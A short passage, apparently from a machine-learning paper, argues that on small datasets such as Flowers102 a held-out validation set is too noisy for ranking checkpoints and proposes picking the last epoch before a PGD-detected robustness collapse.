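On small datasets, a held-out set takes up scarce training images and still gives a noisy estimate of accuracy. A tenth of the 2,040 training images in Flowers102 is only 204 images, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy. That is precise enough to avoid a collapsed epoch but not to rank two good ones. Using the last checkpoint before a detected collapse, or the final epoch if there was none, requires no held-out set because the PGD check can run on training images.
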